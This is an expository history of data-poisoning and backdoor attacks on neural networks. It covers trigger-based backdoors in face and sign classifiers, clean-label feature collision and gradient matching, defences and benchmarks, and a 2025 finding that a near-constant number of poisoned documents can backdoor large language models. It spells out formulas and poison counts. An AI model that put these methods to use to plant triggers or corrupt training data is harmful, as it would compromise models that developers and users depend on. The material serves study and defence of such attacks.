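If a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the face and 200 in the pattern, the mixture has a brightness of 120 at α = 0.2 and 102 at α = 0.02. The attacker can use a faint pattern in the training images, which somebody might inspect, and a stronger one later to trigger the backdoor. With a Hello Kitty cartoon as the pattern, 115 poisoned images at α = 0.02 gave an 83% success rate on test images at α = 0.2. A pattern of random noise is harder to see at the same α. With 115 noise-blended images at α = 0.2, the success rate was 97.4% on test images at α = 0.5 but only 53.7% at α = 0.2.

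Blending changes the whole image, which is difficult to do in front of a camera. Chen and colleagues therefore also used accessories. They pasted a picture of glasses onto each face and left the other pixels unchanged, so a person could later set off the backdoor by wearing the glasses. A combined method applies the blending formula only to the pixels the glasses cover. At α = 0.2, the glasses are hard to notice in the training images. At test time the attacker uses α = 1, equivalent to wearing them.

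This combined method is one source of Chen and colleagues' best-known result, a success rate above 90% with about 50 poisoned images (exactly 57, using medium-sized purple sunglasses as the trigger). With large black-framed reading glasses, 57 images gave a success rate of only 7.25%, and it took 577 images for every pair of glasses they tested to exceed 90%. They suggest that the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the face. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98%, and glasses other than the trigger never set off the backdoor.

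The 57 poisoned images are only about 0.01% of the training set, but they are all labeled as the same person. The average person in the dataset has about 470 images, so poisoned images would make up about 11% of a typical target's images. The training procedure draws 90 images of each person in every pass through the data, so the network would see about ten poisoned images per pass, over 450 passes. The poisoned share of the target's images is probably a better guide to the difficulty of the attack than the poisoned share of the whole dataset.

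Chen and colleagues also photographed five friends from five angles, wearing either real sunglasses or reading glasses. To test the backdoor on one friend, they trained the network on 20 photographs of the other four and up to 180 digitally edited images. With the sunglasses, the attack reached 100% success for two friends after 40 poisoned images, but stayed below 100% for the other three even after 200. Each success rate is based on only five test photographs, so one photograph changes it by 20 percentage points.

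### Defences against added data

Chen and colleagues tried three defences. One looked for names with unusually many images, but the clean data were already so uneven that the poison didn't stand out. Another discarded the 5% of images farthest from the average image, but removed none of the poison in tests of the single-photograph and combined attacks.

The third defence used VGG-Face, a network whose first 37 layers had already been trained on clean data, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned set. This made some triggers much less effective. The faint purple sunglasses needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach 95.1%. But the random-noise pattern reached 99.9% with just 11, so clean pre-training gave no reliable protection.

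### A trigger made from the network's own neurons

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker downloads a published network, adds a backdoor and republishes it. The attacker can read and change every weight but has none of the original training data.

The attacker first chooses the trigger's shape and position, such as a square or a company logo, and a neuron in one of the middle layers. A good choice is the neuron whose incoming weights have the largest total size, because weakly connected neurons are hard to influence. The attacker then adjusts the pixels inside the shape until they strongly activate this neuron. If *n*(*x*) is the neuron's value for an image *x* and *v* is the desired value, each step is

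*x* ← *x* − η*M* ∘ ∇(*v* − *n*(*x*))²

Here η is the step size, and *M* is 1 for pixels inside the shape and 0 elsewhere, so only the trigger changes. In one example, the neuron's value rose from 0 to 107.

Next, the attacker makes substitutes for the missing training data. For a face-recognition network, the attacker starts with the average of many public photographs and changes its pixels until the network confidently identifies it as a particular person. Repeating this for every person the network can recognise produces an artificial training set. The images usually look nothing like the people they stand for, but they help preserve the network's existing behaviour. Smoothing pixel noise in these images raised the final network's accuracy on the original data from 69.7% to 71.4%.

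Finally, the attacker retrains the layers between the chosen neuron and the output. The training data includes each artificial image twice, once without the trigger, labelled with its original class, and once with the trigger, labelled with the target class. Retraining strengthens the connection from the neuron to the target class, while other weights shrink to compensate.

The trigger has to fit the network because an arbitrary logo has a small effect on many neurons. To amplify those effects, retraining would have to change many weights, which would damage the network's ordinary behaviour. In one comparison on the original dataset, a trigger designed for a well-connected neuron worked on 91.6% of images, while one designed for a randomly chosen neuron worked on 47.4%. In another, a trigger designed for an inner neuron worked on 100%, while one designed to activate the target's output directly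 worked on 18.7%. Gu et al. and Chen et al. could use arbitrary patterns, probably because their networks were trained on real data.

Liu and colleagues attacked five applications:

- For face recognition, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 75.4%. The trigger worked on 95.5% of faces from the original dataset and on every face from an outside one.
- In speech recognition, a short burst of background noise made the network hear a chosen number in every test recording. Clean accuracy fell from 99% to 96%.
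- An age-recognition network gave the attacker's chosen age range for every triggered face, and its clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, to 55.6%.
- For a network that judges whether a sentence is positive, the trigger was a sequence of five words. It worked on 90.8% of sentences from the original dataset, and clean accuracy fell from 79.0% to 75.5%.
- In a driving simulator, a billboard beside the road made the car turn right and leave the track.

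A less visible trigger was also less reliable. In face recognition, a square trigger worked on 98.8% of images from the original dataset when it was opaque, but on only 36.2% at 70% transparency.

Liu and colleagues write that they can attack a very complex network within a day, but their timings for the face network add up to 5,231 minutes, or about three and a half days. Producing the artificial training data took nearly all of that time. The other four attacks took about seven hours or less. All of them ran on a laptop, so the attack required far less computation than training a large network from scratch.

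Liu and colleagues also tested transfer learning by adapting the backdoored age-recognition network to recognise gender. The adapted network's accuracy was 76.2% on clean faces and 56.0% on triggered ones, which is close to chance. A network without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, scored 76.7% and 74.8%. Gu and colleagues overlook this test in the 2019 journal version of their paper. They claim to be the first to show that transfer learning is vulnerable and write that Liu and colleagues studied only outsourced training.

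Liu and colleagues knew of Geigel's Trojan, and say their attack differs because it doesn't require interfering with the original training. As a defence, they propose looking at how a network's wrong answers are distributed. The clean face recognition network's errors were spread almost evenly over the people it could recognise, while the backdoored network's errors were concentrated on the target. They don't say whether these included errors on triggered images, which a defender wouldn't normally have.

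### Printed fours and three countermeasures

In *Neural Trojans*, the malicious vendor's trigger is a type of image that the buyer doesn't expect. The buyer wants a network that reads handwritten digits and tests it only on those. The vendor trains it on 60,000 handwritten digits and 864 images of the digit 4 in computer fonts, and gives all the computer-font images a label of the vendor's choice.

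Liu, Xie and Srivastava trained ten versions of this network, one for each possible label. On average, the networks gave the vendor's label to 99.2% of new printed 4s. In one version that label was "4", the correct answer, but even if that version was right every time, the other nine must have averaged at least 99.1%. Clean accuracy was 97.77%, compared with 97.97% for a network without the backdoor. The network had only one hidden layer, so it was not deep in the usual sense, although surveys often list this attack with backdoors in deep networks.

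They tested three countermeasures. The first was a filter that rejects unusual inputs before they reach the network. The defender trains ten simple classifiers on clean data, one for each digit, and rejects any image that none of them recognises. With decision trees, the filter caught 99.8% of the printed 4s but also rejected 12.2% of legitimate digits. With support vector machines, it caught 72.6% and rejected 13.4%.

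The false alarms are a serious drawback when triggers are rare. If one input in 10,000 contained a trigger, the decision trees would reject about 1,220 legitimate digits for each trigger they caught. The trees would also be poorly suited to the single-pixel trigger of Gu and colleagues. A decision tree tests only pixels that vary in its training data. Because the corner pixel is black in every clean digit, the tree would never test it and would give the same answer with or without the trigger.

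The second countermeasure is to continue training the purchased network on clean data. After retraining on 12,000 handwritten digits, a fifth of the original number, the share of printed 4s that triggered the Trojan fell to 5.9%, so Liu, Xie and Srivastava report a 94.1% success rate for the method. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by about 2 points, and a network without the Trojan lost about as much. The backdoor in the Swedish sign network partly survived retraining, but there the user kept the layers that detected the trigger.

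The third countermeasure passes each image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder was trained only on handwritten digits, so it reproduces those well and distorts printed ones. This method stopped 90.2% of the triggers and reduced clean accuracy by 2.36 points, to 95.41%. Unlike the other two methods, it needs no labelled data, and the defender doesn't need access to the network's weights.

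### The four attacks compared

The table gives one representative result from each paper, or two where the experiments differed substantially. It lists clean accuracy first for a network without a backdoor, then for the network with the backdoor.

| Source | What the attacker controls | Trigger | Poisoned data | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, digits (all-to-all) | All of the training, but not the architecture | Bright pixels in a corner | 10% of the training set or more | 99.50% → 99.52% | 99.44% |
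| Gu and colleagues, street signs | All of the training, but not the architecture | Yellow square on a stop sign | Share not reported | 90.0% → 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | A few added images and their labels | Purple sunglasses, faint in training | 57 images added to about 600,000 | 97.83% → 97.5–98.0% | Above 90% |
| Liu and colleagues, faces | A finished network, without its training data | Pattern computed from an inner neuron | Artificial images for every person, with and without the trigger | 78.0% → 75.4% | 95.5% |
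| *Neural Trojans* | All of the training | Printed 4s among handwritten digits | 864 images added to 60,000 | 97.97% → 97.77% | 99.2% |

The success rates can't be used to rank the attacks, because the tasks differ in difficulty and the attackers differ in capability. Chen and colleagues' result is the most worrying for an organisation that trains its own models, since their attacker needs no access to the training process. Of the five attacks, Liu and colleagues' reduced clean accuracy the most, which is understandable because they had to replace the original data with artificial images.

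### Why adding a trigger is enough

None of these attacks needed to solve the bilevel problem. Because the attacker can also alter the test input, the poisoned training examples can be direct examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. If *L* is the loss, *f* the network, *y* the correct label, *x*′ an image with the trigger and *t* the attacker's label, training on the combined data minimises

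Σ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + Σ *L*(*f*(*x*′), *t*)

where the sum on the left covers the clean examples and the sum on the right covers the poisoned ones. Reducing the left sum preserves clean accuracy, and reducing the right sum installs the backdoor. The victim's ordinary training does both, so the attacker doesn't need second derivatives or repeated training runs to design the poison.

As in the invented digit example, the two aims barely conflict. The network also has to generalise, since the attacker will use the trigger on images that were not in the training set. Chen and colleagues expect it to do so, as it does on ordinary data, because the attacker makes the poisoned training images and the later attack images in the same way. The network can learn to recognise a yellow square from examples, just as it learns to recognise a stop sign.

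Not every trigger works equally well, as the black-framed glasses showed. The attacker may still have to experiment with the trigger's size and visibility, and with the number of examples. Liu and colleagues use optimisation to design their trigger, but they keep the weights fixed while adjusting the pixels and only retrain the network afterwards, so neither step has another optimisation problem inside it.

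These simple attacks leave wrong labels in the training data. Anyone who inspects it can see that a stop sign is labelled "speed limit", and a face still has the wrong name even if the sunglasses added to it are nearly invisible. Later researchers developed clean-label triggers, which work without mislabelled images.

### Whether outsourced training is a realistic setting

Chen and colleagues object that an attacker who controls both the model and the training data is less realistic than one who only adds data. A company that trains its own networks has no outside trainer to worry about, and a reputable cloud provider would risk its business by tampering with a customer's model.

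Gu and colleagues point to the demand for rented computing power. Two days before the 2017 deadline for a major machine-learning conference, the price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached its maximum of $144 an hour. This shows that many researchers rented hardware, but it is weak evidence that they let somebody they don't trust do the training, because someone who rents a machine usually still runs their own training code on it.

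Gu and colleagues have stronger evidence about downloaded models. In 2017, and again for the 2019 version of their paper, they examined the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection of trained networks. Users can check a download by computing its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with the published one. By the 2019 version, 20 of the 27 model pages they examined had no hash. One popular model had a hash that didn't match its file, and none of the 25 comments on its page mentioned this. Gu and colleagues suspect that the model's author had forgotten to update the hash, but the unreported mismatch shows that users were not checking.

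Gu and colleagues found a similar problem in Keras, a widely used deep-learning library. Keras was supposed to check the hash of each model automatically, but a bug prevented this. When they replaced the correct hash with zeros, Keras still downloaded and loaded the model. They reported the bug to Keras's developers.

These findings show that an attacker could have replaced an honest model with a malicious one, but they are not evidence that anyone did. Gu and colleagues recommend that authors digitally sign their models, as software publishers do. Checking a signature or hash would reveal later tampering, but not a backdoor inserted by the model's own author.

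The objection is therefore a fair criticism of the experiments with a hired trainer, but it doesn't undermine the broader result. Liu and colleagues' attacker only has to persuade people to download an altered copy of a public model, and Chen and colleagues' attacker leaves the training to the victim. Chen and colleagues do make a demanding assumption of their own, that an insider can add images with false labels without anyone correcting them.

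## Attacks with correct labels and the growth of deep-network poisoning, 2018 to 2021

Most of the 2017 backdoors relied on false labels, and Chen and colleagues had to assume that nobody would correct them. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how easily a defender could find such labels. They stamped a trigger on 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and gave these images a false label. They also trained an ordinary classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss of every training image. A false label usually produces a high loss, because the classifier gives that label a low probability. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random 300 would include fewer than one on average. Anyone who inspected the high-loss images would find stamped pictures with obviously wrong labels.

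An attacker who expects such an inspection needs a clean-label attack. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the name and presented this as a new type of attack, although Newsome, Karp and Song had already misled worm detectors with correctly labelled samples in 2006, and Koh and Liang had altered photographs of dogs and fish without changing their labels. Turner and colleagues also mention theoretical papers that called such attacks "defensible" or "plausible".

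### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues wanted a network to misclassify one particular image, the target, which the attacker could not alter. Suppose the target is a photograph of a fish and the attacker wants the network to classify it as a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, called the base, and changes it slightly so that the network computes almost the same features for it as for the fish. A person still sees a dog and labels it correctly.

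The features are the outputs *f*(*x*) of the last layer before the classification layer. The attacker looks for the poisoned image

*p* = arg min over *x* of ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

where *t* is the target and *b* the base. The first term is small when the features match the target's, the second is small when the image still resembles the base, and β sets the balance between them.

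A slight change to the image can be enough because it affects many pixels at once. For example, a feature might add up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker moves every pixel by 2 brightness levels out of 255, always in the direction that helps, the feature changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 200. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by about 2.

The attacker starts from the base and repeats two steps. A step of gradient descent changes the pixels to bring the features closer to the target's. If *x̂* is the result and λ the step size, the attacker then moves the image part of the way back towards the base:

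*x* = (*x̂* + λβ*b*)/(1 + λβ)

With λβ = 0.25, a pixel that has risen from 100 to 110 goes back to 108.

The poisoned image has the label "dog" but sits among the fish in feature space. If the victim trains only the classification layer, training has to rotate that layer's boundary until the poisoned image is on the dog side. The target has nearly the same features, so it usually ends up on that side too.

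Shafahi and colleagues tested this on the dog-and-fish task that Koh and Liang had used, again with all but the last layer of Inception v3 frozen. They attacked 1,099 test images one at a time, adding a single poisoned image to 1,800 clean ones, and succeeded every time, compared with Koh and Liang's 57% success rate with one altered image. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 points, from 99.5%.

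The 100% success rate was partly due to the experimental set-up. The last layer was trained on 2,048 features from only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that 100% success is not generally possible. They also assume that the attacker knows the network's weights, though not the victim's other training data. They defend the assumption about the weights by noting that many developers build on the same few published networks.

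### What changes when every layer can learn

The attack with one image failed when they trained all the layers of a smaller network. They started from a network already trained on CIFAR-10, added a poisoned frog whose features matched those of an airplane, and continued training. The early layers changed until the poisoned frog's features were back among those of other frogs, while the airplane's features stayed where they were and the boundary in the last layer hardly moved. The attack had exploited a flaw in the early layers, and training on the correctly labelled poison corrected it.

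To keep the poison and the target together, Shafahi and colleagues blended a copy of the target into each base at 30% opacity, much as Chen and colleagues had blended in their triggers. They also used about 50 different bases, so that no simple change to the early layers could separate all of them from the target. This made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. It classified airplanes as frogs in 53% of trials when the airplanes were chosen at random, and in 70% when they were the 50 that the clean network had classified with the least confidence.

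Fifty images are only 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but the method only loosely fits the term "clean-label", because a careful labeller might notice a faint bird in a picture of a dog. The attacker also knew the victim model's starting weights.

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) introduced the convex polytope attack, which was meant to work without knowledge of the victim's network. The attack surrounds the target in feature space with several poisoned images, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. Any linear boundary that has all the poisoned images on one side then has the target on that side too. For example, if a score above 0 means "dog" and three poisoned images score 2, 3 and 7, a target at their plain average scores 4 and is also classified as a dog. The poisoned images no longer have to match the target individually,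 which leaves some room for differences between networks.

### Poison for a network trained from scratch

Feature collision had avoided the bilevel problem, in which the attacker chooses data while anticipating how the victim will train on it. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, returned to that problem with a rougher approximation than earlier researchers had used. Muñoz-González and colleagues had traced the effect of a poisoned point through 60 to 200 training steps. Huang and colleagues looked only two steps ahead:

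*w*₁ = *w*₀ − α∇*F*(*w*₀) and *w*₂ = *w*₁ − α∇*F*(*w*₁)

*F* is the victim's training loss on data that includes the poisoned images, and α is the step size. The attacker calculates how each poisoned pixel affects the target's loss at *w*₂, measured against the false label the attacker wants, and changes the pixels to reduce that loss.

Two steps are a poor guide to a whole training run, so the attacker repeats the calculation on 24 networks at different stages of training. Between updates to the poison, each network trains for one more pass through the clean data. A network that reaches the last stage starts again from new random weights. The poison therefore has to push the weights in the direction the attacker wants at any stage and from any starting point. When Huang and colleagues used a single network, the poison fitted that network's weights too closely and failed on new networks.

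They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 by altering 500 images, or 1% of the training set. Each brightness value could change by at most 8 levels, plus a slight shift in colour. They took ten targets for each pair of classes and trained six new networks on each poisoned dataset. Success rates ranged from 40% to 90%, depending on the architecture and the classes. Feature collision scored 0% at every poisoning rate they tried. When the victim only continued training a known network, altering about 25 of the 50,000 images was enough for a 100% success rate, without blending a copy of the target into them.

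They also uploaded poisoned datasets to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains models for customers without revealing how. The attack succeeded more than 15% of the time with 0.5% of the images altered. Even this modest rate is evidence of a practical risk, because the attacker knew nothing about the victim's network.

These results don't contradict those of Muñoz-González and colleagues, who had tested indiscriminate poisoning on a deep network. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues still considered it unclear whether indiscriminate poisoning could seriously damage deep networks in practical settings.

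### Matching gradients

*MetaPoison* was too slow for large datasets. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated that *MetaPoison* would need more than 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Their own method took less than four hours.

The simplest way to make a network call a particular otter a dog would be to add the otter to the training data with the label "dog". Each training step would then move the weights against the gradient of the loss for that example, *g*ₜ. A clean-label attacker can't add the mislabelled otter, but can alter pictures of dogs so that their combined gradient, *g*ₚ, points in nearly the same direction. The attacker minimises

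1 − (*g*ₜ · *g*ₚ)/(‖*g*ₜ‖ ‖*g*ₚ‖)

which is 0 when the directions agree and 1 when they are at right angles.

For example, if a network had only two weights, *g*ₜ might be (3, 4) and an unaltered picture of a dog might have the gradient *g*ₚ = (4, −3). The product *g*ₜ · *g*ₚ is then 12 − 12 = 0, so a small training step on that picture barely changes the loss for "otter labelled dog". If the attacker alters the picture until its gradient is (4, 3), the product rises to 24 and the measure above falls to 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. A training step of size 0.01 on the altered picture lowers the loss by about 0.24, even though the otter is not in the training data.

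Geiping and colleagues prove that the victim's training lowers the target's loss if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. Their method aligns the gradients for only one set of weights, taken from a trained network. In their measurements, the alignment stayed positive throughout the victim's training, though the proof does not guarantee this.

Ordinary training also includes randomly cropping and flipping images, which can disrupt the attacker's pixel adjustments. On CIFAR-10, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied the same cropping and flipping while designing the poisoned images, the success rate rose to 91.25%.

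In a comparison on an 18-layer network, again with a budget of 1%, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of runs, *MetaPoison* in 42.5% and a version of feature collision in 1.25%. On ImageNet, with a budget of only 0.05%, or about 640 images, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time against a newly trained network. It was less effective against Cloud AutoML, where the false label became the model's top answer in one of five attempts, even with 0.1% of ImageNet poisoned and much larger pixel changes.

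An attack that works on a digital image may not work on a physical object. Cinà and colleagues object that feature collision and gradient matching are each tested on the same target image they were designed for. A camera would photograph the object at another angle or in different light, and the attacker can't know those pixels in advance. A backdoor attacker avoids this problem by adding a trigger to any image.

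### Backdoors with correct labels

Turner and colleagues first tried the obvious way to make a clean-label backdoor, which was to stamp the trigger only on pictures that already belonged to the target class, such as birds. Even when a quarter of the class carried the stamp, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for only one of the ten classes. A network can recognise those pictures as birds from their content, so training does little to strengthen the weights that detect the stamp.

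They therefore made the pictures harder to recognise before stamping them. One method used a generative adversarial network, a model that produces artificial images, to shift each picture slightly towards another class. The more successful method applied an adversarial perturbation, a small change calculated to raise the loss of a separate, already trained classifier. They limited this change to a Euclidean distance of 300. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of that size, spread evenly, alters each value by about 5 levels out of 255.

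With 75 such images, 0.15% of the training set, the trigger had a success rate above 50% for half of the classes. The network's accuracy on clean images didn't noticeably change. Turner and colleagues then measured the network's loss on the poisoned training images without their triggers and found that it stayed high throughout training. This supports their explanation, because it means the network was relying on the trigger to classify those images.

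A stamp in one corner became nearly useless once the victim used random crops and flips. The researchers solved this by putting the pattern in all four corners, and also made it much fainter. The attack then needed at least 300 images to work well. As in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could use a stronger trigger later. Wherever the faint version worked more than 20% of the time, the fully visible one worked almost every time.

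Keeping the labels correct made the attack harder. When Turner and colleagues repeated the original *BadNets* attack on the same dataset, 75 mislabelled images were already very effective, and they required no optimisation.

### A common test for published attacks

By 2020, the published success rates came from experiments too different to compare. In *MetaPoison*, the victim by default trained without random crops or flips, and the feature-collision experiments had mostly used one pair of classes. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a common test. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland, a co-author, had also worked on the feature-collision, *MetaPoison* and gradient-matching attacks.

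They first re-created one of the original experiments for each of four attacks, then changed one condition at a time. When the victim used the most common training algorithm with random crops and flips, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of the convex polytope attack fell from 88% to 19%. Feature collision worked only 7% of the time when the target image was flipped left to right.

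The benchmark then tested every attack under the same conditions. No pixel value could change by more than 8 levels out of 255, and backdoor triggers had to fit in a 5-by-5-pixel square. Every method used the same randomly chosen targets and base images, and most results are averages over 100 trials. In one setting, the victim took a network pretrained on a different dataset and trained only its last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the other, the victim trained a whole network from random weights on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, including 500 poisoned images.

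The table compares each re-created experiment with the benchmark setting closest to it. The hidden-trigger attack uses feature collision to make an ordinary-looking picture resemble, in feature space, one stamped with the trigger. The clean-label backdoor is the 2018 version of Turner and colleagues' attack.

| Attack | Re-created original experiment | Benchmark | Benchmark setting |
|---|---|---|---|
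| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | Last layer only, network known to the attacker |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | Last layer only, network known to the attacker |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | Last layer only, network known to the attacker |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | Whole network trained from random weights |

The figures in the second column come from Schwarzschild and colleagues, so they don't always match what the attacks' inventors published. Shafahi and colleagues reported success rates of only 53% to 70% when all layers could change, so the drop from their own figures is smaller than the one in the table. The drop is still large, even though the early layers were frozen, which should have suited feature collision.

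Every attack tested on CIFAR-10 with frozen layers had a success rate below 10% when the attacker did not know the network. Against networks trained from scratch on that dataset, gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time and every other method less than 3%. On a subset of ImageNet with smaller pictures, Bullseye Polytope, a refinement of the convex polytope attack, succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 32% for gradient matching. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many published methods are no practical threat but that some recent ones give cause for concern.

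They also questioned the usual practice of stating the poisoning budget as a percentage of the dataset. When they kept the poisoned share at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, success rates varied without any consistent trend. A percentage alone therefore doesn't describe how much an attacker has to do.

### Counting the attacks and defences

A table in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, the survey by Cinà and colleagues, lists 44 distinct attacks on image classifiers and related models. The table below groups them by the year the survey gives and the kind of model attacked.

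| Year | Attacks on classical models | Attacks on deep networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2017 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2019 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 2020 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2021 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

A few attacks are hard to classify. Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked both kinds of model, and Koh and Liang retrained only the last layer of a deep network. Both papers are counted as "deep" here. The survey dates some papers by their later conference versions, which puts gradient matching in 2021. It focuses on computer vision and leaves out the attacks on spam filters and worm detectors, so the table doesn't show how much classical work came before 2011.

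Research on classical models continued, with as many attacks from 2018 to 2021 as from 2011 to 2015. Nearly all the growth came from attacks on deep networks, and much of it from backdoors. The survey lists 19 backdoor attacks, all on deep networks, 13 of them from 2020 or 2021.

Research on defences also turned to deep networks. In 2018 Tran and others proposed spectral signatures, a method of finding poisoned examples by looking for outliers in a network's internal features. Neural Cleanse, published by Wang and others in 2019, searches for a small pattern that makes a network misclassify a whole batch of images, since such a pattern probably resembles a trigger. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up TrojAI, a competition in which teams try to tell backdoored networks from clean ones.

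Researchers tested defences against some attacks far more than others. Cinà and colleagues match each defence with the attacks on which its inventors tested it. Their table contains 49 different defences against patch triggers (such as the yellow square on a stop sign), one against targeted attacks that solve the bilevel problem with altered labels, and none against indiscriminate attacks with correct labels. These numbers measure research effort better than safety. Patch triggers are a convenient test for a new defence because they are easy to reproduce, and a defence may also work against attacks on which nobody has tried it.

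### Poisoned documents in language models, 2025

Later research extended poisoning from image classifiers to large language models, which learn to continue text from huge collections of documents. Anyone who publishes a web page may be contributing to that data. Earlier studies of these models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the collection. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on larger collections and the attacker would need to supply more documents.

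Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a backdoor requires a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, not a fixed percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using more data for larger models. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

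If, for example, 100 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, they make up 0.01% of a collection of a million documents and 0.0001% of a collection of 100 million, but the attacker does the same amount of work in both cases. Souly and colleagues conclude that backdoors may be easier to plant in large models than researchers had believed. This conclusion is an extrapolation for models with more than 13 billion parameters.

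The result is compatible with Kearns and Li's limit, even though that limit depends on the share of malicious examples. The limit concerns the error rate on ordinary data, and an attacker who wants to raise that rate has to outweigh a certain fraction of the honest examples. A backdoor only has to change the model's behaviour when the trigger appears. If the trigger is rare enough, adding more clean documents adds almost no examples that contradict the backdoor.

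## Why poisoning research began with classical machine learning

The first attacks on worm detectors came eleven years before the backdoors of 2017. There are two delays to explain, and one explanation may not account for both. The first is that researchers raised the general error rate of classical learners from 2006 but rarely tried this on deep networks before 2017. The second is that backdoors came late for every kind of model. Apart from Geigel's, they appeared in 2017, mostly in deep networks, although classical models had been available all along.

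Researchers rarely say why they chose to attack a particular kind of model. Some reasons appear in their introductions and surveys, but others can only be inferred from the order of events. The inferred reasons are weaker because almost any order can seem inevitable in hindsight.

### Attackers could reach the training data

One explanation is that researchers studied poisoning where somebody had both a motive and a way to corrupt the training data. Spam filters and intrusion detectors met both conditions, because their owners retrained them on traffic that came partly from the people they were meant to stop.

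In 2006, Barreno and colleagues named intrusion detection and spam filtering as applications where learning helps a system cope with changing input, and warned that an adversary could attack the learning itself. In their 2011 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues wrote that spam, intrusion and virus detectors typically used a Bayesian learner or a support vector machine (SVM), periodically retrained on new data. They also claimed substantial evidence that adversaries frequently tried to break the assumptions behind such systems.

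Retraining helps the attacker, as the attack on the network-traffic detector shows. An attacker who added enough extra traffic in one week to raise average volumes by 10% increased the share of later floods that the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%. In a slower version, called Boiling Frog poisoning, the attacker adds a little more traffic every week. Each retraining makes the detector treat the current level as normal, so the next increase looks small. When the extra traffic grew by 5% a week, the detector missed significantly more floods within a few weeks. This gradual attack can't work on a model that is trained only once.

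Exposure also influenced what kind of poisoning researchers tried. Huang, Joseph and colleagues thought it would be hard to trick users into labelling spam as legitimate, but easier to make them label an odd legitimate-looking message as spam. They therefore built an attack that blocks real mail. More generally, they assumed that outsiders can add training examples only to the malicious class. A backdoor that lets spam through needs training messages that contain the trigger and are labelled legitimate, so their assumptions made indiscriminate poisoning a more natural attack than a backdoor.

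Those assumptions were stricter than necessary. Suppose an attacker sends someone 20 harmless messages, each containing the same 30 invented words. The user rightly files them as legitimate, and the filter learns that these words never occur in spam. If the attacker later added the words to an advert, the filter would score it as more likely to be legitimate. A spammer could have attempted this simple clean-label backdoor in 2006.

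The main weakness of the exposure argument is that real attackers mostly didn't use poisoning. Huang, Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that the known attacks on deployed spam filters tended to be evasion, such as disguising suspicious words. They studied poisoning because they found it "more compelling". Exposure therefore shows that poisoning was possible and worth worrying about, but not that researchers were responding to widespread poisoning attacks.

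*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a retrospective on attacks against machine learning, cites two real cases. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because Twitter users had taught it to post offensive comments. The antivirus company Kaspersky Lab was accused of corrupting rival products by submitting misleading samples to VirusTotal, a shared file-scanning service, but denied it. Tay dates from 2016 and the other case is disputed, so neither is much evidence of why research began ten years earlier.

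Deep networks had exposed training data for years before anybody published a backdoor in one, so exposure also doesn't explain the delay. By 2016 the chatbot Tay was learning from anyone who wrote to it. Biggio and Roli point to a less obvious risk, which is that many developers reuse networks trained on ImageNet, so poison in that one dataset could spread to many products.

### Small models allowed exact attacks

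One explanation for why poisoning research began with classical machine learning is that the mathematics is more tractable. An attacker can calculate how a small convex model will respond to a change in its training data, but the same calculation for a deep network is enormous.

The 2012 attack on SVMs fits this argument well. It computes its gradient from properties of the SVM's optimal solution, as AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022) noted when the paper won a prize ten years later. Biggio and Roli wrote in 2017 that the same approach is "not practical" for deep networks, because it takes too much computation and the gradients become unstable. Since Biggio had worked on both problems, this is good evidence of why optimised indiscriminate attacks were slow to reach deep networks. Any explanation of why he and his colleagues chose SVMs is still an inference.

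This explanation fits the earliest attacks poorly because they didn't involve solving an optimisation problem. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* calls the attacks of 2006 and the years just after "heuristic" and says they targeted particular applications and had no common mathematical formulation. If researchers weren't looking for an exact solution, the possibility of finding one can't have drawn them to spam filters.

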